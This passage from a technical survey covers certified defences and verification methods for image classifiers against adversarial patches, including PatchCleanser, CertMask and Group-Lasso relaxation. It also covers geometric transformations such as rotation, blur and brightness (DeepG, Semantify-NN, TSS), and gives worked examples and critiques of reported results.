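*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does the opposite and hides only a small part of the image. If a mask covers the whole patch, the network receives an image with no adversarial pixels. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so every possible position must be covered by at least one mask in the set.

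A row of six pixels with a patch two pixels wide shows how few masks this takes. The patch can occupy pixels 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 or 5–6. Five masks of width two would cover these one by one, but three masks of width three are also enough:

- The mask on pixels 1–3 covers 1–2 and 2–3.
- The mask on pixels 3–5 covers 3–4 and 4–5.
- The mask on pixels 4–6 covers 5–6.

Masks that start s pixels apart must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to fully cover every patch of width p. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, six masks along each side have to start 33 pixels apart and be 64 pixels wide. The resulting 36 square masks cover all 37,249 possible patch positions, and each mask hides about 8% of the image.

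PatchCleanser classifies an image as follows:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks in turn and classifies the results. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they don't, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer, adds every mask in the set on top of it, and classifies again. If all of these answers agree with the minority answer, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer from the first round.

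To certify a labelled test image, Xiang and colleagues run the network on the clean image under every single mask and every pair of masks. With 36 single masks and 630 pairs, this takes 666 runs. If all 666 predictions are correct, no patch of the assumed size can change the final result.

To prove this, let y be the correct label and M a mask that covers the patch. With M applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the network predicts y with or without a second mask. The first-round predictions therefore can't all be the same wrong label. A wrong minority prediction can't pass the second round, because M is among the added masks and again yields y. If the majority prediction is wrong, the prediction under M is in the minority and passes the second round, so the procedure returns y before it falls back on the majority.

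The table shows results on ImageNet with a vision transformer, which scores 84.8% without any defence.

| Patch | Share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% square | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% square | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% square | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 64 × 64 | 8% | above 80% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 | 25% | above 80% | 20.5% |

The best earlier method in the comparison by Xiang and colleagues certified 26.0% at the 2% size, with 54.6% clean accuracy. PatchCleanser improves on this by a large margin with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which is unusual for a certified defence. However, it requires a lot of computation, taking 672 milliseconds per image. Using fewer, larger masks reduced this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%.

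PatchCleanser works with any classifier without changing its architecture. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on images with two large blank squares, using a technique called Cutout, but they describe this step as optional.

### When the mask hides the answer

PatchCleanser needs this kind of training to work well on traffic signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of German road signs against patches covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the images.

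A road sign's meaning depends on a small symbol at its centre, and one mask can hide the whole symbol. Each of the four central masks raised the smaller network's error rate to between 50% and 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images under random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the central ones. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for a small convolutional network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50, a larger standard network. Clean accuracy under the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points respectively. The baseline was trained without Cutout, which Xiang and colleagues used by default, so some of the gain probably comes from occlusion training in general rather than from these particular masks.

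### Newer masking methods

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent certified accuracy on ImageNet, 75.5% at the 2% patch size. This is 13.4 points above PatchCleanser, but it needs a caveat. CertMask uses a single round of masks that covers every patch position k times, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and one class has exactly k votes, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class.

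Their four theorems prove that the masks cover every patch often enough, but this doesn't guarantee that the voting rule returns the right class. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch yield the correct class, and one other mask does too, giving that class seven votes instead of six. If the attacker has turned all the remaining votes to one wrong class, the rule returns that class. An attacker may not be able to do this on a given image, but coverage alone doesn't rule it out, so the 75.5% shouldn't count as certified accuracy without a further proof.

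The claimed saving in computation is also doubtful in this setting. With 48 × 48 masks and a 32 × 32 patch, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's 666 combinations.

The best certified accuracy backed by PatchCleanser's proof is lower, at 64.9% for the 2% patch size, with 82.4% clean accuracy. Lyu and colleagues quote these figures for *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which keeps the double masking but trains the classifier on harder occlusions. *PatchCURE* (2023) instead aims to reduce running time by masking a network's intermediate features as well as its input.

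Other work changes what the certificate promises:

- **An alarm instead of an answer.** Certified detection guarantees that the system either answers correctly or raises an alarm. Xiang and colleagues measured up to 74.3% certified accuracy for Minority Reports, an earlier masking method of this kind, although the figure dropped to about 60% at PatchCleanser's level of clean accuracy. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certificates for almost all the images that its classifier gets right. An attacker can still force constant alarms, which is a serious problem in a car without a driver.
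- **A place among the top answers.** *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among the k highest-ranked ones. With patches 96 pixels wide, it still certified 29.9% to 57.3% of samples, depending on the setting.
- **Images that arrive with a patch.** PatchCleanser certifies only clean, labelled images. *MRCert* (2026) works towards certificates for images that an attacker may already have altered, the case that Cullen and colleagues accused the field of neglecting.

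Object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, have received less attention. A patch can make a detector miss an object, so a useful certificate has to guarantee that a detection remains. *DetectorGuard* (2021) is a certified defence against such hiding attacks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that list several objects in an image but not their locations. In 2023, VNN-COMP added CCTSDB-YOLO, a benchmark for verifying a traffic-sign detector against patches.

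### Checking an ordinary network position by position

All these defences change how the system makes a prediction. To certify the network itself, an owner can verify one box for each position of the patch and keep the smallest margin, as Chiang and colleagues did with interval bounds. For a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, this method requires 28 × 28 = 784 runs, and the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels in the image.

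Chiang and colleagues trained their networks to make these bounds tight. On MNIST, they certified 91.6% of images against 2 × 2 patches and 62.0% against 5 × 5 patches. On CIFAR-10, their largest network reached 30.3% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches and 47.8% clean accuracy, both well below the later results with bands. Training that network on every patch position was too slow, so they trained on a small sample of positions and checked all of them afterwards. They did not expect the method to scale to ImageNet.

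Any verifier that handles boxes can check the enumerated positions, whether or not it uses interval bounds. Neighbouring positions produce similar verification problems, and Das and colleagues cite earlier tools that reused parts of proofs when the patch moved, which saved a lot of computation on some networks.

### One relaxation for all positions

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, try to avoid enumeration. They divide the pixels into m groups that don't overlap and let the attacker change k of them. Write d_g for the change to the pixels of group g. The attack set contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 for which

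‖d_g‖₂ ≤ ε·G_g for every group g, with G_g ∈ {0, 1} and G₁ + … + G_m = k.

The variable G_g is 1 if the attacker uses group g. The verifier maximises the score of a chosen wrong class minus the score of the correct class. If the maximum is negative, no attack in the set can raise the wrong class's score above the correct class's score.

Two features make this problem hard, and Nakagawa and colleagues relax both. One is the network itself. A ReLU with input z and output a satisfies a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0, and the last condition contains products of unknowns. The method collects the number 1, all the inputs and all the neuron outputs in a vector v and uses the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries are the products. The conditions are linear in P. A true P has rank 1, which is difficult to enforce, so the method requires only that P be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues). Optimisation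 over such matrices is called semidefinite programming.

The other difficulty is the yes-or-no choice of groups. The Group-Lasso relaxation drops the variables G_g and limits the total change instead:

‖d₁‖₂ + ‖d₂‖₂ + … + ‖d_m‖₂ ≤ kε.

This is sound because in any real attack at most k of the terms are positive and none exceeds ε. The relaxed set therefore contains every attack, and a negative maximum over it proves that every attack fails.

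Nakagawa and colleagues also tried two simpler sets. Full-Group lets every group change by ε, and the ℓ2 relaxation only limits the ℓ2 norm of the whole change to kε. On average over 50 images, the maximum was 0.34% higher with Group-Lasso than with the version that keeps the yes-or-no variables, 20.76% higher with the ℓ2 relaxation, and 92.82% higher with Full-Group.

The 0.34% figure leaves out any precision lost in the semidefinite relaxation of the network, because the version with yes-or-no variables already includes that relaxation. The test also used MNIST digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels and a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, which classified about 52% of the digits correctly. The problems had to be this small because the yes-or-no version is slow. On a network with layers of 20 neurons, it took 116 seconds, while Group-Lasso took 0.08 seconds.

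The verification rates come from full-size MNIST digits, with k = 1 and groups of four pixels. Each rate is the share of 100 test images verified against one chosen wrong class, not all nine.

| Network | Training | ε | Group-Lasso | Best older verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | ordinary | 0.02 | 86% | 80% |
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | adversarial | 0.10 | 91% | 70% |
| 3 layers of 100 neurons | ordinary | 0.02 | 69% | 84% |
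| 3 layers of 100 neurons | adversarial | 0.30 | 69% | 4% |

The second row gives the headline result, 91% against at most 70%. The older verifiers appear to have had a harder property to prove, because they checked balls that allow changes across the whole image. The third row therefore weakens the case for the new method. An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball of the same radius contains every attack on a single group, so the older tools proved a stronger property on more images.

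Enumeration, which verifies each possible patch location separately, would be a fairer baseline. Nakagawa and colleagues dismiss it because the computation "grows exponentially with the number of possible attack locations", but for a single patch it grows only linearly. A grid of 2 × 2 squares divides an MNIST image into 196 groups, so an ordinary verifier would need 196 runs, each with four free pixels. Their experiments don't include this test, which may well favour the older tools because they are fast on small boxes.

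### How the pixel groups differ from a patch

The attack set of Nakagawa and colleagues is much narrower than the set of attacks using a patch that can be placed anywhere in the image. The pixel groups sit on a fixed grid, so a real 2 × 2 patch can overlap four of them. Covering all 729 positions of such a patch would require k = 4 instead of k = 1, but the set would then also include attacks on four separate squares scattered over the image.

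The limit on the size of the change matters more. With ε = 0.1 and four pixels, the attacker can change one pixel by 0.1 or all four by 0.05 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. A sticker can turn four black pixels white, which requires ε = 2. The certificates in the table therefore cover faint local changes but not stickers.

For k above 1, the ℓ2 baseline is also looser than it needs to be. The groups don't overlap, so the squares of their changes add up:

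‖x − x*‖₂² = ‖d₁‖₂² + … + ‖d_m‖₂² ≤ kε².

A radius of √k·ε is therefore enough, but Nakagawa and colleagues use kε. The two are equal for k = 1, so the results above stand. For k = 10, a radius of about 3.2ε is enough, instead of 10ε. In their one experiment with k = 10, on the smaller network with adversarial training, Group-Lasso verified 80% of images and the ℓ2 set verified 66%. A ball with less than a third of the radius might close that gap. Their proof that Group-Lasso is always at least as tight as the ℓ2 set also fails for the smaller ball.

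Group-Lasso is also loose when k is above 1, because it allows a single group to change by kε, although no attack in the model exceeds ε. Adding the Full-Group limit would exclude images with these larger changes and keep the method sound.

Scale is a further obstacle because the matrix P has a row for every input and every neuron. The larger MNIST network needs 1,095 rows, and an ImageNet image would need more than 150,000 for the input alone. Nakagawa and colleagues leave larger networks to future work and acknowledge that a fixed grid may not match real patches. They suggest the grid could still describe where an attacker can put a sticker, which excludes places such as the sky.

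### From a digital patch to a printed sticker

PatchCleanser's certificate covers every possible content of the patch, including the effects of faded ink, glare on the sticker and imperfect printing. In this respect, it is stronger than a physical attack requires. Most of what it leaves out concerns the patch's size, the number of patches and their surroundings.

The defender has to assume a maximum patch size, and the proof no longer applies if the real patch is larger. When Xiang and colleagues assumed four times the true area, clean accuracy barely changed, but certified accuracy declined. A certificate for square patches also covers any shape that fits inside the square, but not a long strip of tape that extends beyond it. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against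 all these rectangles and 68.2% against 1% squares.

Certifying an image against several patches is harder than certifying it against one. For two patches, PatchCleanser has to check every combination of up to four masks. With a set of 36 masks, that means 66,711 combinations, compared with 666 for one patch. Its certified accuracy was 45.8% against two squares that each cover 1% of the image, and 63.2% against one square that covers 2%. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that the guarantees of the band and block methods may not hold for irregular marks spread over several parts of an image.

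A sticker can also cover the part of the object that determines its class. If it hides the digits of a speed-limit sign, no classifier can recover the speed limit from the image. Masking makes this problem worse because each mask is larger than the patch. In the traffic-sign experiments, a 5 × 5 patch required 9 × 9 masks, which hide more than three times as many pixels, and certification applies two masks at once. Some signs therefore fail certification even though a person could still read them with the sticker in place.

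Finally, the certificate assumes that every pixel outside the patch stays unchanged. But a real camera takes each picture from a new angle, and resizing or compressing the picture can spread the sticker's colours past its edge. Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches and name physical stickers as future work. A certificate for a sticker seen by a moving car's camera would have to cover both the patch and changes to the rest of the picture, which none of the methods here does. They also don't cover printed three-dimensional objects or projected light, which can alter much more of the scene.

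## Rotation, scaling, blur and brightness

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes almost every pixel, some by a lot, although the picture still shows the same thing. Changes in lighting have a similar effect. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) cut an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to about 20% by shifting the brightness by up to 40%.

A single number, the angle or the brightness shift, determines all of these pixel changes together. The perturbation set is

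S = { g(x*, κ) : κ in K },

where x* is the original image, g is the transformation, κ contains its parameters and K is their allowed range, such as all angles from −10° to 10°.

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Rotating the image from −10° to 10° moves that point along a curve, and varying two parameters moves it over a curved surface. The smallest box around the curve also contains a vast number of images that no rotation produces.

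### A line inside a box

A brightness change adds the same number b to every pixel. If b ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, the possible versions of the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.5) from the first worked example form a straight line from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.7). The smallest box containing this line is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 around the original image.

Suppose a classifier's margin is x₁ − x₂, so its prediction depends on which pixel is brighter. The margin is 0.1 everywhere on the line, so the classifier is robust to the brightness change. But the box also contains (0.4, 0.7), where the margin is −0.3. The classifier therefore isn't robust on the whole box, and even a perfect verifier can't prove robustness there.

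The mismatch grows with the size of the image. Shifting the brightness of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 20 levels either way gives 41 versions, whereas the box contains 41³⁰⁷², a number with 4,955 digits.

If brightness changes only in whole levels, the network's owner can test all 41 images. Angles vary continuously, so no finite set of tests can cover them all. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that correct answers at 30° and 30.00009° don't rule out an error in between.

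### Rotating one pixel by one degree

To rotate an image, software goes through the pixels of the new image and calculates where each one came from. For a pixel at (i, j), measured from the centre, and an angle θ, the source point is

(i cos θ + j sin θ, −i sin θ + j cos θ).

For the pixel at (10, 0) and an angle of 1°, this gives (9.9985, −0.1745). No original pixel lies exactly there, so the software averages the four around it. In bilinear interpolation, the weight of each is (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance). With some made-up pixel values, the calculation looks like this:

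| Original pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.9 | 0.8242 | 0.7418 |
| (10, −1) | 0.1 | 0.1743 | 0.0174 |
| (9, 0) | 0.8 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |
| (9, −1) | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

The new value is 0.76. One degree of rotation has darkened the pixel by about 36 of the 256 brightness levels, more than four times the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Pixels farther from the center move more, and in the corner of an ImageNet image the source point moves almost three pixels per degree.

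At larger angles, the source point enters a new square of four pixels and the formula changes, which puts a kink in the curve. Over a range of ±30°, this pixel's source point moves about ten pixels, so the pixel's value can rise and fall several times.

Rotating an image traces a curve in pixel space, and this curvature limits the range of angles a verifier can certify in one pass. Mohapatra and colleagues show that if a verifier based on linear relaxation certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every image in their convex hull. For a wide range of angles, the hull contains blends of differently rotated images, some of which may belong to another class. The verifier therefore has to split the range and certify each part separately.

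### DeepG: two lines for every pixel

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, bound each pixel's value between two linear functions of the transformation's parameters. Their system, DeepG, treats the whole transformation, including the interpolation, as one function, whereas earlier methods bounded every sine, product and maximum separately and lost precision at each step.

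Their example follows one pixel of an MNIST digit through rotations from 0 to π/4 (45°). DeepG finds the lower line in three steps:

1. It samples some angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then finds the line that stays below all the samples and is closest to them on average, 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. This line may rise above the true curve between samples, so DeepG bounds the largest violation. It computes a Lipschitz constant L for the gap between curve and line. Within a small interval, the gap can't fall below its value at the midpoint minus L times half the interval's width. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the worst bound until the result is precise enough. Here it finds a violation of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
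3. It lowers the line by the sum of the two, 0.10. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is a sound lower bound for every angle in the range.

The same procedure gives the upper line. At an angle of 0, the lower line guarantees a value of at least 0.97, while a constant lower bound over the whole range could be no higher than 0.44, the pixel's value at one of the samples. The lines also bound every pixel in terms of the same angle. If one pixel darkens with the angle while another brightens, the verifier doesn't have to assume that both are at their darkest at once.

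*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) speeds up DeepG by replacing its iterative steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could be moved up, so the tool tries each sample in turn and calculates the best slope directly. It then bounds how far the line could rise above the true pixel value, using a uniform grid instead of splitting intervals one by one. For CIFAR-10, it used 1,887 grid cells for each degree of rotation.

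Super-DeepG certified the same 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 images as DeepG for rotations of up to 10° either way, but took 7.6 seconds per image instead of 2,390. It's unclear how much of the speedup comes from the better algorithm and how much from better hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Faster certification also makes it practical to split the rotation range into smaller intervals, which improves precision. On MNIST with rotations of ±30°, Super-DeepG certified 86% of images with intervals of 6° and 98% with intervals of 1°, which matches the share the network classified correctly before rotation.

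However, splitting does not make up for loose bounds. Cohen and colleagues also tested FGV, a very fast verifier from 2022 that relies on interval bounds. On the same CIFAR-10 network, FGV certified 6% of images with 10,000 parts and 23% with either a million or ten million, while Super-DeepG certified 65% with 20 parts. FGV works much better on networks trained for it, where it reached 63% on CIFAR-10, about the same as Super-DeepG.

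Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, tightened the enclosure by using several lines for each bound. The lower bound follows the highest of its lines at each point and the upper bound follows the lowest, which keeps the enclosed region convex. With two lines per bound and no splitting, they verified 48% of 50 MNIST images on a small convolutional network in a 10° rotation setting, compared with 20% for single lines.

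The advantage of two lines over one almost disappears when the range is split. For CIFAR-10 images with a rotation of 2° and a shear of 2% (a slant, as in italic type), the rate was 66% with two lines and 65% with one. The reported rate for DeepG was 54%, but Batten and colleagues attribute most of the gain to their more precise network verifier. Cohen and colleagues later certified 98 of 100 MNIST images using single lines and 1° intervals, compared with 91 of 100 for the published piecewise method. So far, splitting the range more finely seems to help more than adding lines.

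### Semantify-NN: the transformation as extra layers

Mohapatra and colleagues place the transformation in front of the network as additional layers. The combined network takes the parameters as its input, and the original image becomes part of its fixed weights. An existing ℓp verifier can then check a small ball of parameters, which may have only one or two dimensions. For brightness and contrast, the extra layer computes

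min(max((1 + c)·x + b, 0), 1) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), with z = (1 + c)·x + b,

where c is the change in contrast and b the change in brightness. The two ReLUs clip the pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1.

The two-pixel network from the first section shows the benefit. Its margin was ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, and interval bounds over the box gave −0.3. When the brightness shift b is the only input and no clipping is needed, the two neurons receive 1.1 + 2b and 0.1. For b between −0.2 and 0.2, the first value lies between 0.7 and 1.5. Interval bounds now give a margin of at least 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is the exact minimum. The proof for the whole box needed a linear relaxation and a split.

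Colour changes also suit this method. As the hue moves around the colour wheel, the red, green and blue values follow straight segments, which one layer of ReLUs can reproduce exactly. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average certified hue shift was 1.7° when Mohapatra and colleagues converted the change into separate limits for each pixel. Adding the ReLU layer raised it to 21°, and adding splitting as well raised it to 58°. A search found failures at 87° on average, so the true average limit lies between 58° and 87°. These are average ranges for one randomly chosen wrong class, so they can't be compared with certified accuracy.

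Rotation is much harder to handle this way. An original pixel affects a given new pixel only over a tiny range of angles, so its influence plotted against angle is a narrow spike, which straight lines fit badly. Mohapatra and colleagues found that they would need to split the range of angles into about 40,000 parts. They reduced the work by letting many parts share one linear relaxation, wide enough to be valid for all of them. With intervals of 0.5°, each divided into 100 such parts, they certified an average of 43° on a small convolutional MNIST network, where attacks succeeded at 48°. On a CIFAR-10 network, they certified 11°, while attacks succeeded at 31°.

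DeepG's approach therefore looks better for rotation and scaling, and extra layers are a natural choice for colour and lighting.

### Blur and other filters

Blur fits the layered approach particularly well. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a table of weights called a kernel. For a fixed image, the result is linear in the weights. If three neighbouring pixels have values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, a full horizontal blur with equal weights turns the middle one into 0.5. If a parameter t mixes the original image with the blurred one, the middle pixel becomes 0.8 − 0.3t. Every pixel is an exact linear function of t, so the relaxation adds no error before the image reaches the network.

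This covers only one blur pattern at varying strength. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends verification to a continuous space of kernels. Its framework, VeriDou, can also combine such a distortion with independent noise on every pixel, as happens when a camera moves in poor light.

Across several angles of motion blur, VeriDou proved 156 to 185 test problems safe under the restricted blur patterns, but only 53 to 126 under the combined changes, which include the noise. Duong and colleagues conclude that the restricted patterns miss possible adversarial examples. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) addresses the same weakness in existing verifiers, most of which treat changes to different pixels as independent. It uses the term structural robustness for resistance to the coordinated changes that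 transformations and filters produce.

### TSS: voting over transformed copies

TSS adapts randomized smoothing to transformations. To certify a classifier against brightness changes, it classifies many copies of the image with random brightness shifts and returns the most common answer. If an attacker first shifts the brightness by b, every random shift ε becomes b + ε. The attack only moves the centre of the noise, so the usual smoothing formula applies to b instead of the pixels.

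If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and 90% of the votes go to one class, the formula certifies any brightness shift up to about 0.38. A shift of that size has an ℓ2 norm of about 150 in an ImageNet image, while the ImageNet results for pixel noise in the first section were for radii of 1 and 2.

The argument works for any transformation where applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once with a different parameter. Li, Rimanic and colleagues call such transformations resolvable. Gaussian blur is resolvable because the squared radii of two successive blurs add. Shifting an image by whole pixels is also resolvable if the software fills the gap at the edge with a reflection of the image. For blur, whose radius can't be negative, the team found that exponential noise certifies a larger range than Gaussian noise of the same variance.

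Their brightness formula has no clipping. In a stored image, a pixel that would rise above 1 stays at 1, and darkening the image afterwards doesn't restore the lost detail. Clipped brightness changes are therefore not resolvable, and the certificate doesn't strictly cover them. Semantify-NN includes the clipping.

Rotation and scaling aren't resolvable either. Each rotation averages neighbouring pixels, so turning an image by 15° twice gives a slightly different picture from turning it by 30° once. TSS covers the curve of rotated images with a chain of ℓ2 balls instead:

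1. It rotates the image to N evenly spaced angles.
2. At each angle, it adds ordinary pixel noise, collects votes and calculates a certified ℓ2 radius.
3. It computes an upper bound M on the interpolation error, which is the largest ℓ2 distance from any image on the curve to the nearest of the N rotated images.

If M is smaller than every certified radius, the balls cover the whole curve, so the answer stays the same at all angles in the range.

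To bound M, TSS compares images on a second, finer grid of n angles inside each interval and uses a Lipschitz constant to limit how much the image can change between those angles. This constant grows with each pixel's distance from the centre and with the contrast along its path. The finer grid requires no votes, and on CIFAR-10, with N = 556 and n = 200, computing the bound took less than two seconds per image. The votes take far longer, because each of the 556 angles can require up to 10,000 noisy copies. One image could therefore need more than five million runs of the network, although TSS stops early at each angle once the result is clear.

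TSS also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, because rotation would otherwise leave undefined pixels in the corners. This removes about a fifth of a square image.

### How wide a range each method certifies

Cohen and colleagues report deterministic results on 100 test images. Li, Rimanic and colleagues use 500 images and allow a 0.1% probability of error. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

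| Transformation | Data | Range | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | MNIST | ±30° | 98.0% | deterministic |
| Rotation | MNIST | ±50° | 97.4% | probabilistic |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 65.0% | deterministic |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 70.6% | probabilistic |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 63.6% | probabilistic |
| Rotation | TinyImageNet | ±5° | 18.0% | deterministic |
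| Rotation | ImageNet | ±30° | 30.4% | probabilistic |
| Scaling | CIFAR-10 | ±1% | 75.0% | deterministic |
| Scaling | CIFAR-10 | ±30% | 58.8% | probabilistic |
| Scaling | TinyImageNet | ±2% | 36.0% | deterministic |
| Scaling | ImageNet | ±30% | 26.4% | probabilistic |
| Brightness | ImageNet | ±40% | 70.0% | probabilistic |
| Gaussian blur | ImageNet | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | probabilistic |
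| Translation | ImageNet | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | probabilistic |

The perturbation ranges differ more than the certified percentages. Scaling a CIFAR-10 image by 1% moves its edge by less than a fifth of a pixel, so the deterministic 75% result covers a very small range of scalings. When Li, Rimanic and colleagues ran DeepG on CIFAR-10 with scaling of ±30%, it certified nothing.

The most encouraging deterministic results are on TinyImageNet. The network came from a VNN-COMP benchmark, was not trained for geometric robustness, and classified 59% of the images correctly. A network trained with FGV for the same rotations had a clean accuracy of only 26% and a certified accuracy of 13%.

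TSS scales to full ImageNet, but its models there may be no more accurate under attack than undefended ones. On ImageNet with rotations of ±30°, an undefended network classified 37.0% of images correctly under the strongest attacks that Li, Rimanic and colleagues tried, and the TSS model classified 37.8% correctly. With scaling of ±30%, the undefended network scored 49.8% and the TSS model 36.4%. Stronger attacks might lower the undefended network's scores, but someone who only wants a network that copes with rotated and resized photographs may gain nothing from the defence. The benefit is clear on CIFAR-10, where the undefended network scored 21.4% under attack with rotations of ±30° and the TSS model scored 69.4%.

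### Combining transformations

A real photograph may be rotated, enlarged and dark at the same time. A verifier that splits the parameter range into cells has to run on every cell, and each new parameter multiplies the number of cells. Rotations of ±30° in steps of 1° give 60 cells. If scaling, shear and brightness each need ten parts, the total rises to 60,000.

The time needed to compute the linear bounds grows in the same way. With N grid cells per parameter, Super-DeepG evaluates N^d cells for d parameters. At 1,887 cells per parameter, each part of the range would need about 3.6 million cells for two parameters and about 6.7 billion for three. A coarser grid is faster but makes the bounds looser.

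Deterministic certificates for combinations of transformations have therefore covered only small ranges of parameters. Batten and colleagues needed four cells for their CIFAR-10 result, which combined 2° of rotation with 2% of shear. Cohen and colleagues tested only one kind of transformation at a time. Their one experiment with two parameters shifted MNIST digits by up to one pixel horizontally and vertically. They used 100 cells and certified 98 of 100 images.

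TSS has certified larger combinations:

| Transformations | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 61.4% | 26.8% |
| The same, plus any change with ℓ2 norm up to 0.05 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% |
| Scaling ±30% and brightness ±30% | 54.2% | 23.4% |
| The same, plus any change with ℓ2 norm up to 0.05 | 51.2% | 22.6% |

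Adding brightness changes lowers certified accuracy by only two to five percentage points. The combination of blur, translation, brightness and contrast is still resolvable, and TSS certified 32.8% of ImageNet images against a moderate version of it, with shifts of up to ten pixels and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%. None of these experiments combines rotation with scaling.

Other researchers treat the network as a black box and search the space of transformation parameters for the worst combination. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2023) does this with a global search based on Lipschitz bounds. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, run a single curve through the whole space, so the search has only one dimension. They tested networks as large as ResNet-152,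 as well as vision transformers, on ImageNet.

Covering the parameter space to a given precision with the curve still takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with d in the worst case, because the distance between two points in that space shrinks only in proportion to the d-th root of their distance along the curve.

The method also estimates how quickly the network's output can change, and if the estimate is too low, it could accept a network that fails. Zhang and colleagues prove soundness only under certain conditions. They found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmarks, including SoundnessBench, which supports soundness but does not prove it. Cohen and colleagues exclude the method because they class it as unsound.

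### Images just off the curve

A certificate for exact rotations leaves out some of the rotated images that occur in practice. Software that saves a rotated photograph usually rounds every value to one of 256 levels, which moves the image slightly off the curve of exact rotations. If the rounding errors are evenly spread, the typical ℓ2 distance is about 0.06 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4 for an ImageNet image, both larger than the allowance of 0.05 in the table above. Most certificates probably have enough slack to cover the rounding error, but a careful specification would include it, as VeriDou's combined perturbations could.

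The choice of formula also limits what a certificate covers. A program that uses a different interpolation method produces a different curve, which a certificate for bilinear interpolation doesn't cover. A brightness shift adds the same amount everywhere, so it doesn't model a shadow that darkens only part of a scene. All of these formulas edit a finished, flat picture, so they don't describe how the view changes when the camera moves.

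## Camera movement and three-dimensional sensing

When a camera moves a few centimetres to the side, near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones, and previously hidden surfaces come into view. Editing the first picture can't reproduce the second, because the first doesn't show those surfaces. A certificate for camera movement therefore usually needs a model of the scene as well as an image.

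The perturbation set contains one image for every camera pose in an allowed range. A pose has six parameters, three for position and three for angle. Pitch tilts the camera up or down, and yaw turns it left or right. Roll tips it sideways, which has the same effect as the planar rotation in the previous section.

### Why pixels jump

Let (X, Y, Z) be the position of a scene point relative to the camera, with Z the depth, or distance along the viewing direction. A simple camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, and image centre (c_x, c_y) shows that point at

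u = f·X/Z + c_x, v = f·Y/Z + c_y.

If several points fall on the same pixel, the nearest one hides the others.

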